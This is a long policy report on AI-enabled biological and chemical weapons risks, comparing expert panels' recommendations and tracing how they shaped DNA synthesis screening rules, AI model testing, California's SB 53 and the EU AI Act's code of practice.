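The rest of the committee's advice in this area is about investment. It wanted five federal departments, among others, to keep funding research on infectious agents and to build disease surveillance networks with health agencies abroad. It wanted health and defence agencies to pay for AI-designed vaccines and treatments. It also proposed a public–private partnership, modelled partly on Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The partnership would give the government continuous access to AI tools and computing power and could start work quickly in an emergency.

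The committee thought AI might help defenders more easily than attackers. An antibody, a single protein, is far easier to make from a computer design than a whole virus. In early 2020, scientists published the structure of the coronavirus's spike protein six weeks after its genetic sequence came out. AI could now predict a similar structure in hours.

The time saved may be modest, though. Six weeks is a fairly small part of the year or so that the first COVID-19 vaccines took, and their developers built on years of earlier work on a related virus. AI would probably save more time with a virus whose relatives nobody had studied.

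This advice is in tension with the if-then strategy. The committee says that developers will need data from research on infectious agents to train AI for vaccines and disease surveillance. But its first two triggers describe data linking a virus's sequence to its virulence or spread, so agencies that follow the advice on research may well meet those triggers themselves.

An agency that pays for a dataset knows about it years before anyone can download it, so it could require a review as a condition of the grant and decide before publication who should have access. Guerra suggests something close to this, with large public projects to produce the data needed for cures and tiered access to the datasets most open to misuse. Researchers already handle human genome data in a similar way to protect people's privacy.

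### When would a conditional rule fail?

An if-then rule protects people only if someone permanently monitors for its trigger. The committee named two bodies to do this, but it can't provide their staff or budget. Companies keep much of their biological data private, and Guerra is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities and research institutes. Evaluators would therefore have to follow work all over the world, most of it harmless.

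They would also have to recognise when a trigger had been met. The committee's fourth trigger is met if models "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus". Officials could reasonably disagree about whether the models behind the AI-designed phages that King and colleagues announced in September 2025 met this condition. Most of the designs failed, and those that replicated all resembled a known virus, though at least one was arguably a new species. The trigger also doesn't specify that the virus must infect people.

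The ambiguity should do little harm in this case, because the response is only an assessment, and an unnecessary assessment takes few resources. If the response were a ban on publishing such models, the same ambiguity would lead to a long dispute.

The data triggers would have been less useful here. King and colleagues succeeded without data linking sequences to traits, so an official waiting for such data would have had no warning. The committee acknowledged that nobody has a method for working out how much data a model needs, which makes it hard to set a numerical threshold for data in advance.

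A correct warning can still come too late. Suppose a government takes six months to notice that AI models have gained a dangerous ability and then three years to build a safeguard, while a capable group needs two years to exploit the ability. The safeguard would arrive 18 months too late. Even if the government had noticed immediately, the safeguard would have been a year late.

Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, also can't be reversed, and the developer can no longer enforce safety controls afterward. Guerra's team tested several such models and found that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If officials check a trigger only after release, it is too late to control the copies people already have.

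Conditional rules are still useful, but these problems limit where they fit. They work well for measures that a government can impose quickly but are burdensome to keep in place, such as restricting who can use a hosted tool. A measure that takes years to set up and does little harm before it is needed, such as a laboratory that can trace the source of an outbreak, is better started before any trigger is met. For open-weight models and open datasets, the test has to come before publication.

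### Nine safeguards for different attackers

RAND's strategy starts from the attacker. Guerra and her colleagues considered what different kinds of people and organisations could do at each step before an attack, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and where a safeguard might get in their way. RAND divides the resulting nine measures, which it calls mitigations, into four groups:

| Measures | Number | What they involve |
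|---|---|---|
| Restricting access to information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-source models; managed access to sensitive AI systems |
| Screening | 1 | Checks on more of the biological products that attackers would need, and on the customers who order them |
| Deterrence | 3 | Early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and a rapid response to outbreaks |
| Detecting misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use; sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments |

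The first two groups are most useful against a lone person with little money or training, who may give up if a chatbot refuses to help or a supplier turns down an order. A state can train its own model and make its own DNA. RAND hopes a state will decide against an attack if it expects others to identify it as the attacker and contain the outbreak quickly. This assumes that the attacker fears retaliation or wants a military result. Deterrence would have little effect on someone who expects to die and only wants to kill as many people as possible, although a fast response could still save many of the victims.

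Monitoring matters because an attacker might try several AI models, ask several DNA suppliers for quotes and buy materials from separate vendors, so that each company sees only one ambiguous request. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, the pattern becomes visible only when someone connects these requests, which requires a central information-sharing system that no single body can provide. Such a system would inevitably collect data on many innocent scientists. It would also attract spies, so choosing who runs it is as important as deciding whether to have it.

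*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, describes one kind of safeguard in more detail. It proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for who counts as a legitimate user and methods for verifying them. Managed access would also make it easier to oversee how people use a tool. It might have spared the mpox researchers their delay by checking who they were instead of blocking the sequence for everyone.

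The Academies committee was more sceptical about some of these ideas. It thought guardrails inside design tools, logs of who uses them and screening for users' intentions might be impractical, and ineffective against sophisticated actors. RAND agrees that sophisticated actors can get past access controls, so it adds deterrence and detection.

RAND also warns that several of the nine measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Screening, for example, would delay an attacker by only a few days if a foreign supplier accepted an order that American suppliers had refused. Safeguards on open-source models have the same weakness, since people can download a model from another country. A better response to outbreaks, however, would protect Americans regardless of what other governments did.

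The strategy in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) is aimed at catastrophes at least ten times as large as COVID-19. COVID-19 has caused about seven million confirmed deaths, so the threshold is roughly 70 million, or 700 times the death toll in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about epidemics. The institute's 0.3% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many lives RAND's strategy would save. The strategy's nine measures also might not be the best choice against a poisoning that killed several hundred people.

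Focusing on the worst cases is partly a value judgement, which some of RAND's funders may share. RAND's *AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists its funding sources as RAND's own investment fund and gifts, including one recommended by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings or recommendations.

### How much do three layers stop?

The argument for layering safeguards (often called defence in depth) is that an attacker has to get past all of them. Suppose each of three safeguards stops half of all attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A fourth such safeguard would halve that share.

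But if the same people defeat all three safeguards, 50% of attempts get through, and the second and third add nothing. This could happen if half the attackers were insiders with scientific jobs. They would qualify for managed access, pass a DNA supplier's customer checks, and look normal to anyone monitoring their use of AI.

The safeguards' failures are probably partly correlated. Suppose half of the attempts come from unskilled people, who get past each safeguard 10% of the time, and half from skilled people, who get past each one 90% of the time. Each safeguard on its own still stops half of all attempts. Together, the three let through 0.1% of the unskilled attempts and 72.9% of the skilled ones, or 36.5% overall. That is nearly three times the 12.5% that would get through if the failures were independent.

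In this example, a fourth safeguard of the same kind reduces the share only to 32.8%, while a measure that deters half of the skilled attackers and no one else reduces it to about 18%. This difference is the best argument for RAND's mixture of methods. Once unskilled attackers rarely succeed, another filter aimed at them achieves very little, even if it performs well in tests with novices.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The forecasters who expected safeguards to cut the risk of an epidemic by about two-thirds judged them as a package, so their answers don't show how much each safeguard contributes or whether the safeguards would fail together. A government could learn something about this by hiring one team to try to get past several safeguards in a row, using harmless substitutes, instead of having a different team test each one.

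### From a list of measures to a plan

Before "improve screening" can become a plan, someone has to decide who should do it and how to tell whether it has worked. RAND and Helena, an organisation that runs projects on global problems, held two workshops in Washington in 2026 to work out such details.

*Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how 22 participants, including AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists, worked in small teams on 14 and 15 January. The teams proposed measures against weaknesses in AI models, supply chains and governance. For each measure, they identified what it depended on, how it might fail and what it would sacrifice. They also drafted early roadmaps and set out who would be responsible for what.

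RAND's second workshop, on 7 May, was smaller and more political. It brought together 15 experts in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign policy, who turned the January proposals into implementation plans. Each plan included measures of success, the resources needed, the people and institutions whose help was essential, and likely obstacles.

For screening, a hypothetical plan of this sort might make one government agency responsible, give it a budget and staff, and have it send disguised test orders to suppliers every year. It would measure success by the share of test orders that suppliers caught. Counting the companies that had signed a pledge would be easier, but a company can sign and still screen badly. The plan would also need to cover an obvious way to fail, such as a customer splitting an order between two suppliers.

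Work like this often shows that no organization could take responsibility for a popular idea. The danger is that 15 invited guests can assign a job to an agency or company that never agreed to do it. Neither workshop could commit anyone's money. The workshops also aren't independent support for RAND's August strategy, because four of its six authors, including Guerra, had written up the January meeting.

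### Deciding what to pay for

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense approached the problem through spending. It held a public meeting on AI in June 2026, and in July it made AI the sixteenth technology priority in its Apollo Program for Biodefense, its 2021 plan for technologies to prevent pandemics. *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, published by the Atlantic Council, which now hosts the commission, calls the commission the only body of its kind made up of former senior policymakers from both parties. The commission's advice probably takes this form because its members know how Congress spends money.

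The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants investment in six areas:

- surveillance and forecasting of disease in people, animals, plants and the environment
- diagnosis, vaccines and treatments, and planning for outbreaks
- tools to work out where an outbreak came from, and whether AI designed the organism
- watermarks and similar marks that make AI-generated sequences traceable
- secure facilities for testing AI models before release
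- screening that adapts to new threats, at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and benchtop machines that make DNA

It also recommends that the government and AI developers share information with each other. Developers need the government to tell them what attackers might try, and government agencies need access to the most advanced commercial models to understand what those models can do.

The first two areas would be worth funding even if AI never helped an attacker, because natural outbreaks are certain to continue. The case for watermarks is weaker, because they work only if the attacker uses a tool that adds them and then doesn't remove them. The commission's later study on attribution, *Seeking the Source*, concludes that the country is still not fully ready to determine who carried out a biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

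The commission's account of the risk is more selective than the Academies' or Bengio and colleagues'. It cites trials in which people with modest scientific training wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had an AI model. It doesn't mention the laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which AI made no clear difference to success at the core tasks, so a reader of the commission's paper alone would think the evidence consistently showed that AI helps novices. The omission matters more for the testing facilities than for surveillance, because the case for spending on the facilities depends on how much the models help.

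The commission gives no sums of money and doesn't rank the six areas, so a congressional committee that can afford only three of the programme's 16 technology priorities gets little help in choosing. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) went further by cutting a longer list of safeguards to seven, chosen for feasibility and impact. They include filters on biological design tools, payments to people who find flaws in safeguards, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks on the records behind a design before anyone makes the DNA. But ranking by feasibility can easily favour measures that existing institutions find convenient. An AI company could start paying people to find flaws within weeks, while a surveillance network needs years of funding and the cooperation of other countries.

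## Which panel recommendations have become United States policy?

Expert panels have recommended tighter checks on DNA orders, government testing of AI models and more openness from AI developers. By the end of 2026, federal policy or California law included some version of each. Showing that the panels were responsible is much harder, because officials may already have been planning these measures or may have got the ideas from companies, campaign groups or their own staff.

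A panel is more likely to have influenced a decision if the decision-makers commissioned its advice for that decision, if the decision or an official explanation of it cites the advice, and if nobody else had already proposed the same measure.

None of these is conclusive. A government may commission a report and ignore it, or cite one to justify something it had already decided to do. A missing citation doesn't prove much either, because officials also learn a lot from conversations. RAND describes how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, went to brief government officials next to the White House in 2023 with a dozen test tubes in a sealed container. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if properly assembled, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. His demonstration may have impressed officials more than a long report would, but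 outsiders can't trace its effects.

Earlier proposals for a measure help show whether the government would have adopted it without a panel's endorsement. Suppose a measure has enough supporters to give it a 60% chance of adoption, and a panel's endorsement raises this to 70%. If the government adopts the measure, there is only about a one-in-seven chance that the endorsement made the difference.

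### The order that asked for two reports

In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden directed the Department of Homeland Security to evaluate how AI might help people make CBRN weapons, and to recommend how the government should regulate or oversee models that could do so. He also called for the Academies' study of AI and biosecurity. The order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The reporting threshold was 10^26 computing operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

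Homeland Security's report, finished in April 2024, found that AI could lower the barriers to a CBRN attack for people at every level of skill. It also warned that weaknesses in US rules on biological and chemical security, and in their enforcement, could combine with wider use of AI to make deliberate and accidental harm more likely. The department recommended continued exchanges between government and AI developers, shared guidelines for testing and releasing models, and protection for sensitive chemical and biological data that developers might otherwise use in training. Most of these recommendations relied on cooperation and did not need a new law.

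The report passes the commissioning test, but it can't have influenced the order that requested it. It was supposed to inform a later decision about overseeing risky models, which the government had not made when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The revocation ended the developers' duty to report their training runs and tests. The Homeland Security report stayed public, but no agency had to act on it. Some of its ideas reappear in later policy, but AI companies and research institutes had proposed them too, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the report influenced policy. The Academies published their study two months after the revocation. The government kept its AI testing institute and its rules on synthesis screening but altered both.

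### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

Synthesis screening is the clearest example of expert advice becoming federal policy, but much of the advice had nothing to do with AI. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists showed that they could make a virus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and gene synthesis companies formed a consortium with a common screening protocol in 2009. In 2010, after receiving 22 responses to a draft, the Department of Health and Human Services published its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which was voluntary, like the earlier measures.

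The 2023 order used federal money to change that. Agencies that fund life-science projects would make screening a condition of their grants, according to an official explanation quoted in Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then published the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which says it was released "as directed by" the order. This is the best-documented link in this history, but it connects a policy to an order rather than to a panel.

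According to the National Academies, the framework required suppliers to screen orders and customers, report suspicious orders, keep records, protect their computer systems and attest that they were screening. The attestation was the weak point because suppliers mostly vouched for themselves.

Parts of the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety and security of biological research, which required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's notice *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In July 2025 his AI Action Plan called for requiring every institution with federal research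 funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary attestation.

The replacement came 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. The old timetable still applied in the meantime, and under it suppliers would have to detect sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, as well as those that resemble something on a government list, from 13 October 2026. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had still not appeared.

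Pressure for a stricter rule grew during the delay. Five Republican and five Democratic members of Congress wrote to the White House asking for mandatory standards, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group that supports a screening law. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff's office (2026) asked OSTP whether it was considering tighter rules and what further authority it needed from Congress.

The same month, life sciences researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in a letter that appears in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of American synthetic DNA companies, according to one of the organisers in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They asked Congress for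 a law, but the policy that followed five months later, on 5 November 2026, was an executive one.

### Whom does the November 2026 policy bind?

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another institution, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from suppliers that meet federal standards. The main sources for the duties described below are NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary for research institutions.

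| Who | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Buy only from certified suppliers |
| Suppliers that want to sell to them | Screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
| Makers of benchtop machines that want to sell to them | Build machines that refuse any job a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
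| The standards agency NIST | Set screening standards, verify the screeners and test whether they and the suppliers catch dangerous orders |
| The health and agriculture departments | Keep a public list of certified suppliers |
| Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals | Nothing |
| AI developers as such | Nothing |

The Congressional Research Service explains that responsibility for compliance rests with DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily with the developers of design tools or AI models. An AI company that takes federal life sciences funding and buys DNA has the same duties as any other customer, but one that only trains a model to design DNA has none, even if a customer later orders what the model designed.

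Institutions that violate the policy can lose grant funding immediately and be ineligible for it for up to five years. NTI points out that one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the law against defrauding the government. The requirements take effect in stages until October 2027.

Several experts welcomed the policy but thought it left large gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of *Science*'s reporting. He doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said the policy would make misuse harder, but he criticised its vague wording, the minimum length for screening and the exemption for privately funded researchers.

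Gigi Gronvall, who served on the Academies committee, pointed out that the requirements cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. She also wanted more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness, because people can alter DNA in ways that don't involve ordering it.

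Private buyers are probably the largest gap. A supplier that serves both universities and private companies may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers can save money by not screening. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes from a DNA supplier's point of view that careful companies face costs and delays and may lose orders to competitors that skip the checks. A funding condition reduces those competitors' advantage but does not remove it.

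### Did a panel bring it about?

The Academies committee probably did not prompt the government's screening mandate. The government did not commission the committee's study to decide on screening rules, and the committee asked for more research on screening, not for the mandate that was later adopted. The committee did say that screening software built into benchtop machines would remain important, and the new policy requires these machines to refuse unauthorised jobs. But the 2024 framework already covered sales of the machines, so the government had taken up the problem before the committee published.

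RAND's August 2026 strategy and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's July advice also favoured better screening, but they came more than a year after the order that required a new policy. They could have affected the policy's details or helped to get it finished, as could the open letter, which came 13 months after the order.

EBRC (2025), a consortium of researchers from universities, industry and government, advised OSTP on how to carry out the order. It strongly supported the order's call for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. The order already contained those words, so EBRC's support is not evidence that it caused the decision.

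None of the panels therefore originated the idea of screening nucleic acid synthesis. ARI lists the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress, among the bodies that had put screening on their agendas. Even earlier, a bill called the Securing Gene Synthesis Act had proposed mandatory standards. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes the political momentum to security concerns shared by both parties, industry support for binding rules and biosecurity incidents. This explanation is more convincing than the claim that a single report persuaded the White House.

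Experts still had an effect. They developed the methods, wrote the early guidance and kept the subject under discussion for two decades. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) thank "champions inside and outside of government" for the November policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects and has campaigned for screening, so they have an interest in saying that advocacy worked. But one of them, Tessa Alexanian, had spent years building an open-source screening tool and advising on policy. A government can learn more about whether a rule will work from someone with that experience than from a panel that meets for a few months.

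Congress has not passed the mandatory screening law that the open letter requested. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and apply the rules to every supplier. A later president could revise the November policy, but repealing a law would take another vote in Congress. AI executives can easily support such a law because its duties would fall mainly on other companies, but many DNA suppliers also want it, even though they would have to pay to comply.

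### Research in a laboratory and on a computer

Executive Order 14292 also directed OSTP to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on research that could make pathogens more dangerous. That policy had an unusually clear link to an expert panel, because it drew on oversight changes that the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, had recommended in 2023.

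The White House released the replacement, the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, on the policy's three principles. These are that some research is too risky to pursue, that everyone in biomedical research must assess and monitor risks, and that researchers, institutions and funders must answer for how they evaluate and report those risks.

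A scientist might use an AI model to design a change that would make a pathogen much more dangerous. The ban applies if she plans to make the altered pathogen and the work meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. It generally does not apply if she only develops the model or studies the design on a computer. The Congressional Research Service identifies one exception, for computational work that involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern.

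This boundary fits the Academies committee's emphasis on physical production and its wariness of early restrictions. Leaving most computational work alone protects vaccine research, but the policy would not stop an American team from publishing a model that could design dangerous viruses, and the ban could not stop someone in another country from then trying to make one.

Even so, the evidence that the committee influenced the policy is weak. The committee's sponsor wanted an assessment of AI, not a new rule on laboratory research. The order came from a long political dispute over gain-of-function experiments that intensified during the COVID-19 pandemic. A ban on the most dangerous experiments is compatible with the committee's advice to keep funding research on infectious agents, but institutions that interpret the ban broadly may stop some of that research.

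### Testing models, and the bills in Congress

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The AI Action Plan then made it responsible for evaluating frontier models for national security risks. A federal team therefore continued to test models for some of the same dangers, although the new name suggested a break with the previous administration.

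The Academies committee asked this institute and the Department of Defense to develop an if-then strategy for biological AI. Neither appears to have published one, and testing models is only part of such a strategy. The institute was already more than a year old when the committee reported, so the report can't have led to its creation.

Companies take part in CAISI's tests by agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, no federal law gives an agency broad regulatory authority over AI. If a test result is worrying, CAISI can only tell the company and other parts of the government. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger system, in which frontier developers would have to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency.

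Congress has considered smaller steps. S. 3952 would have NIST develop standards and evaluation tools for AI, and includes provisions against the use of AI to develop CBRN threats. S. 4363 would direct the next national biodefense threat assessment to examine the risks of engineering biology and how to modernise the relevant laws and programmes. The bill would produce more advice without requiring anyone to test a model. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards that make biological datasets ready for use in AI. The standards could help vaccine researchers, but they might also cover the kinds of data that the Academies committee wanted the government to watch.

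Both AI companies and several panels had recommended model testing before 2026, so it is hard to credit any one panel or company for these bills. Any of the three bills that hasn't passed when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The biotechnology commission, by contrast, includes sitting members of Congress. In September 2026 its chair, Senator Todd Young, and two fellow commissioners in the House joined colleagues in introducing bills to protect biotechnology facilities and genetic data from malicious actors (The Legal 500, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). The commission also announced the bills. Few panels could show a closer link between their work and proposed legislation, but these bills are not about AI and CBRN weapons, and a commissioner's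 sponsorship doesn't guarantee that they will pass.

### California's expert report and SB 53

The strongest case of a panel influencing a law on frontier AI is in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. He asked a group of experts to advise the state on what to do instead. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group.

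The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and independent researchers who test models, and that companies report harmful incidents. It also noted that the evidence of AI's contribution to CBRN risks had grown since the draft three months earlier. The report did not endorse a particular bill.

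In July Senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, expanded a narrower bill, SB 53, to include many of these ideas, within weeks of the report's publication. Newsom, who had commissioned the report for this purpose, signed the bill in September 2025, and his office linked it to the experts' recommendations.

The law deals with CBRN weapons mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk. The definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, and so contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks, report on new models by the time they release them, and notify the state's emergency services office of critical safety incidents. They can be fined up to $1 million per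 violation.

The law requires a company to publish and follow thresholds that it chooses itself, but sets no maximum level of uplift. This is close to the experts' preference for transparency over detailed technical rules, but it leaves the decision about CBRN risk to the developer.

The definition also sets a baseline by excluding information that someone could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. It is less clear how the exclusion applies when a model walks a user through public information and works out why an experiment failed, although much of the practical uplift may come from this kind of help.

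SB 53 follows the report less closely on outside testing. The experts wanted the state to encourage independent evaluation. The law requires developers to disclose how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. The experts also recommended thinking carefully about which companies a law should cover, since computing power alone is an imperfect guide to danger. SB 53 covers general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 operations to train and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A small, specialised biological design tool is normally not covered, although the 2023 federal order had set a much lower threshold for such tools.

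SB 1047 had already listed mass casualties from CBRN weapons among the harms it was meant to prevent, so the experts did not introduce the subject into California's debate. Their report probably had a substantial influence on the change from a bill about liability and mandatory precautions to a law mainly about disclosure, but very little on the decision to include CBRN risks.

### How strong is each link?

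| Recommendation | Government action | Status in late November 2026 | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security: shared guidelines for testing and releasing models | None that clearly followed from the report | The order that requested the report is revoked | Weak: commissioned, but the planned decision never came |
| Academies: an if-then strategy for biological AI | CAISI tests models for biological and chemical risks | No published strategy apparent | Weak: the testing institute came before the report |
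| Various panels: better synthesis screening | 2024 framework, then the November 2026 policy | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 | Moderate for two decades of expert work, weak for any one AI panel |
| Open letter: mandatory screening by law | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not enacted | Weak: one of many calls for a measure others had already proposed |
| Academies: avoid early restrictions on biological research and AI tools | July 2026 policy leaves most purely computational work outside its ban | Released | Weak: similar reasoning, but the policy has other origins |
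| Various panels: more testing and assessment of AI-related risks | S. 3952 and S. 4363 | Not enacted | Weak: many others wanted the same |
| California's experts: transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Strong for disclosure, weak for the inclusion of CBRN risks |

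## How do expert findings enter law and treaties outside the United States?

The European Union's AI law gives experts a formal role. Experts led the drafting of the code that shows companies how to meet their legal duties, and since June 2026 a panel of 60 experts has been able to warn the European Commission, the EU's executive, about dangerous models. The British government, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and the United Nations also receive expert advice on AI and CBRN weapons, but they don't have to act on it. Members of the biological weapons treaty are still negotiating whether to have permanent scientific advisers.

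### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks serious enough to affect health, safety or society across the EU. The Act describes these duties only broadly, so it provides for a code of practice that details how companies can meet them.

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, which began in autumn 2024. They published three drafts for comment by about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups, and finished in July 2025, two months after the Act's deadline. The Act required the Commission and a board of national representatives to assess whether the code was adequate, and in August 2025 they decided that it was. The drafters therefore knew from the start that their work would receive a formal response, which is unusual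 for expert advisers.

The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk covers accidents as well as attacks, and includes models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious people or significantly increase the harm they could do. A signatory must test its model, work out how the harm could happen, and estimate its likelihood and severity. It must also define levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules.

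The drafters went further on outside testing than California did in SB 53. Signatories normally have to use independent evaluators, but may go without them if they can't find qualified ones or if the model is about as safe as one they have already assessed. As in California, each company still chooses its own risk levels, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply.

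The drafters turned a general worry about CBRN risks, already mentioned in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, into a list of tasks. This is probably among the most direct effects that experts have had on any government's rules about AI and CBRN weapons.

Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties and show in some other way that it does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, while SB 53's limit is $1 million per violation.

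### Sixty experts who can issue an alert

The AI Act also provides for a permanent scientific panel. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an unofficial guide, explains the panel's powers.

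The main route in the EU is the "qualified alert". A simple majority of the scientific panel's members can issue one if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can add models that took less. The alert must give facts and reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask for measures to reduce the risk.

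The Commission doesn't have to do any of this. But once it has received an alert, it can't claim later that nobody warned it.

A third of the members can also take a smaller step and ask the Commission to demand information from a company, though the AI Office may refuse. This lower threshold could be important for CBRN risks. If only five of the 60 members knew enough biology to recognise a worrying test result, they would have to persuade 15 colleagues to seek the company's data, but 26 to issue an alert.

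The example may be realistic, because the European Commission describes the panel members' experience as covering frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, and does not mention biology, chemistry or weapons. The experts also can't have conflicts of interest involving AI providers, which rules out company employees like those who have served on National Academies committees. This makes the panel more independent of the companies, but its members will know less about how the companies' tests work.

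Five weeks after the appointments, the guide by artificialintelligenceact.eu described the alert procedure but didn't mention any alerts, and it is unclear whether the panel has issued one since. The panel can't issue an alert about a specialised biological design tool, because alerts cover only general-purpose models.

### Britain commissions advice and tests models

The British government started the *International AI Safety Report* at Bletchley and still supports it. Its AI Security Institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, publishes it. The institute also tests frontier models, including for chemical and biological misuse. It is part of the government's science and technology department, so its findings only have to pass within the department to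 reach the ministers who run it.

The most visible effect is on the institute's own work. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on serious security risks, with chemical and biological weapons as the first example. This decision changed what officials study but placed no duty on anyone outside government.

No binding rules have followed in Britain. Developers let the institute test their models by agreement, and no law requires them to assess CBRN risks before a release. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it has not passed such a law. In October 2024 it published voluntary guidance on synthesis screening for suppliers and customers. The first full *International AI Safety Report* came out three months later, so it can't have prompted the guidance.

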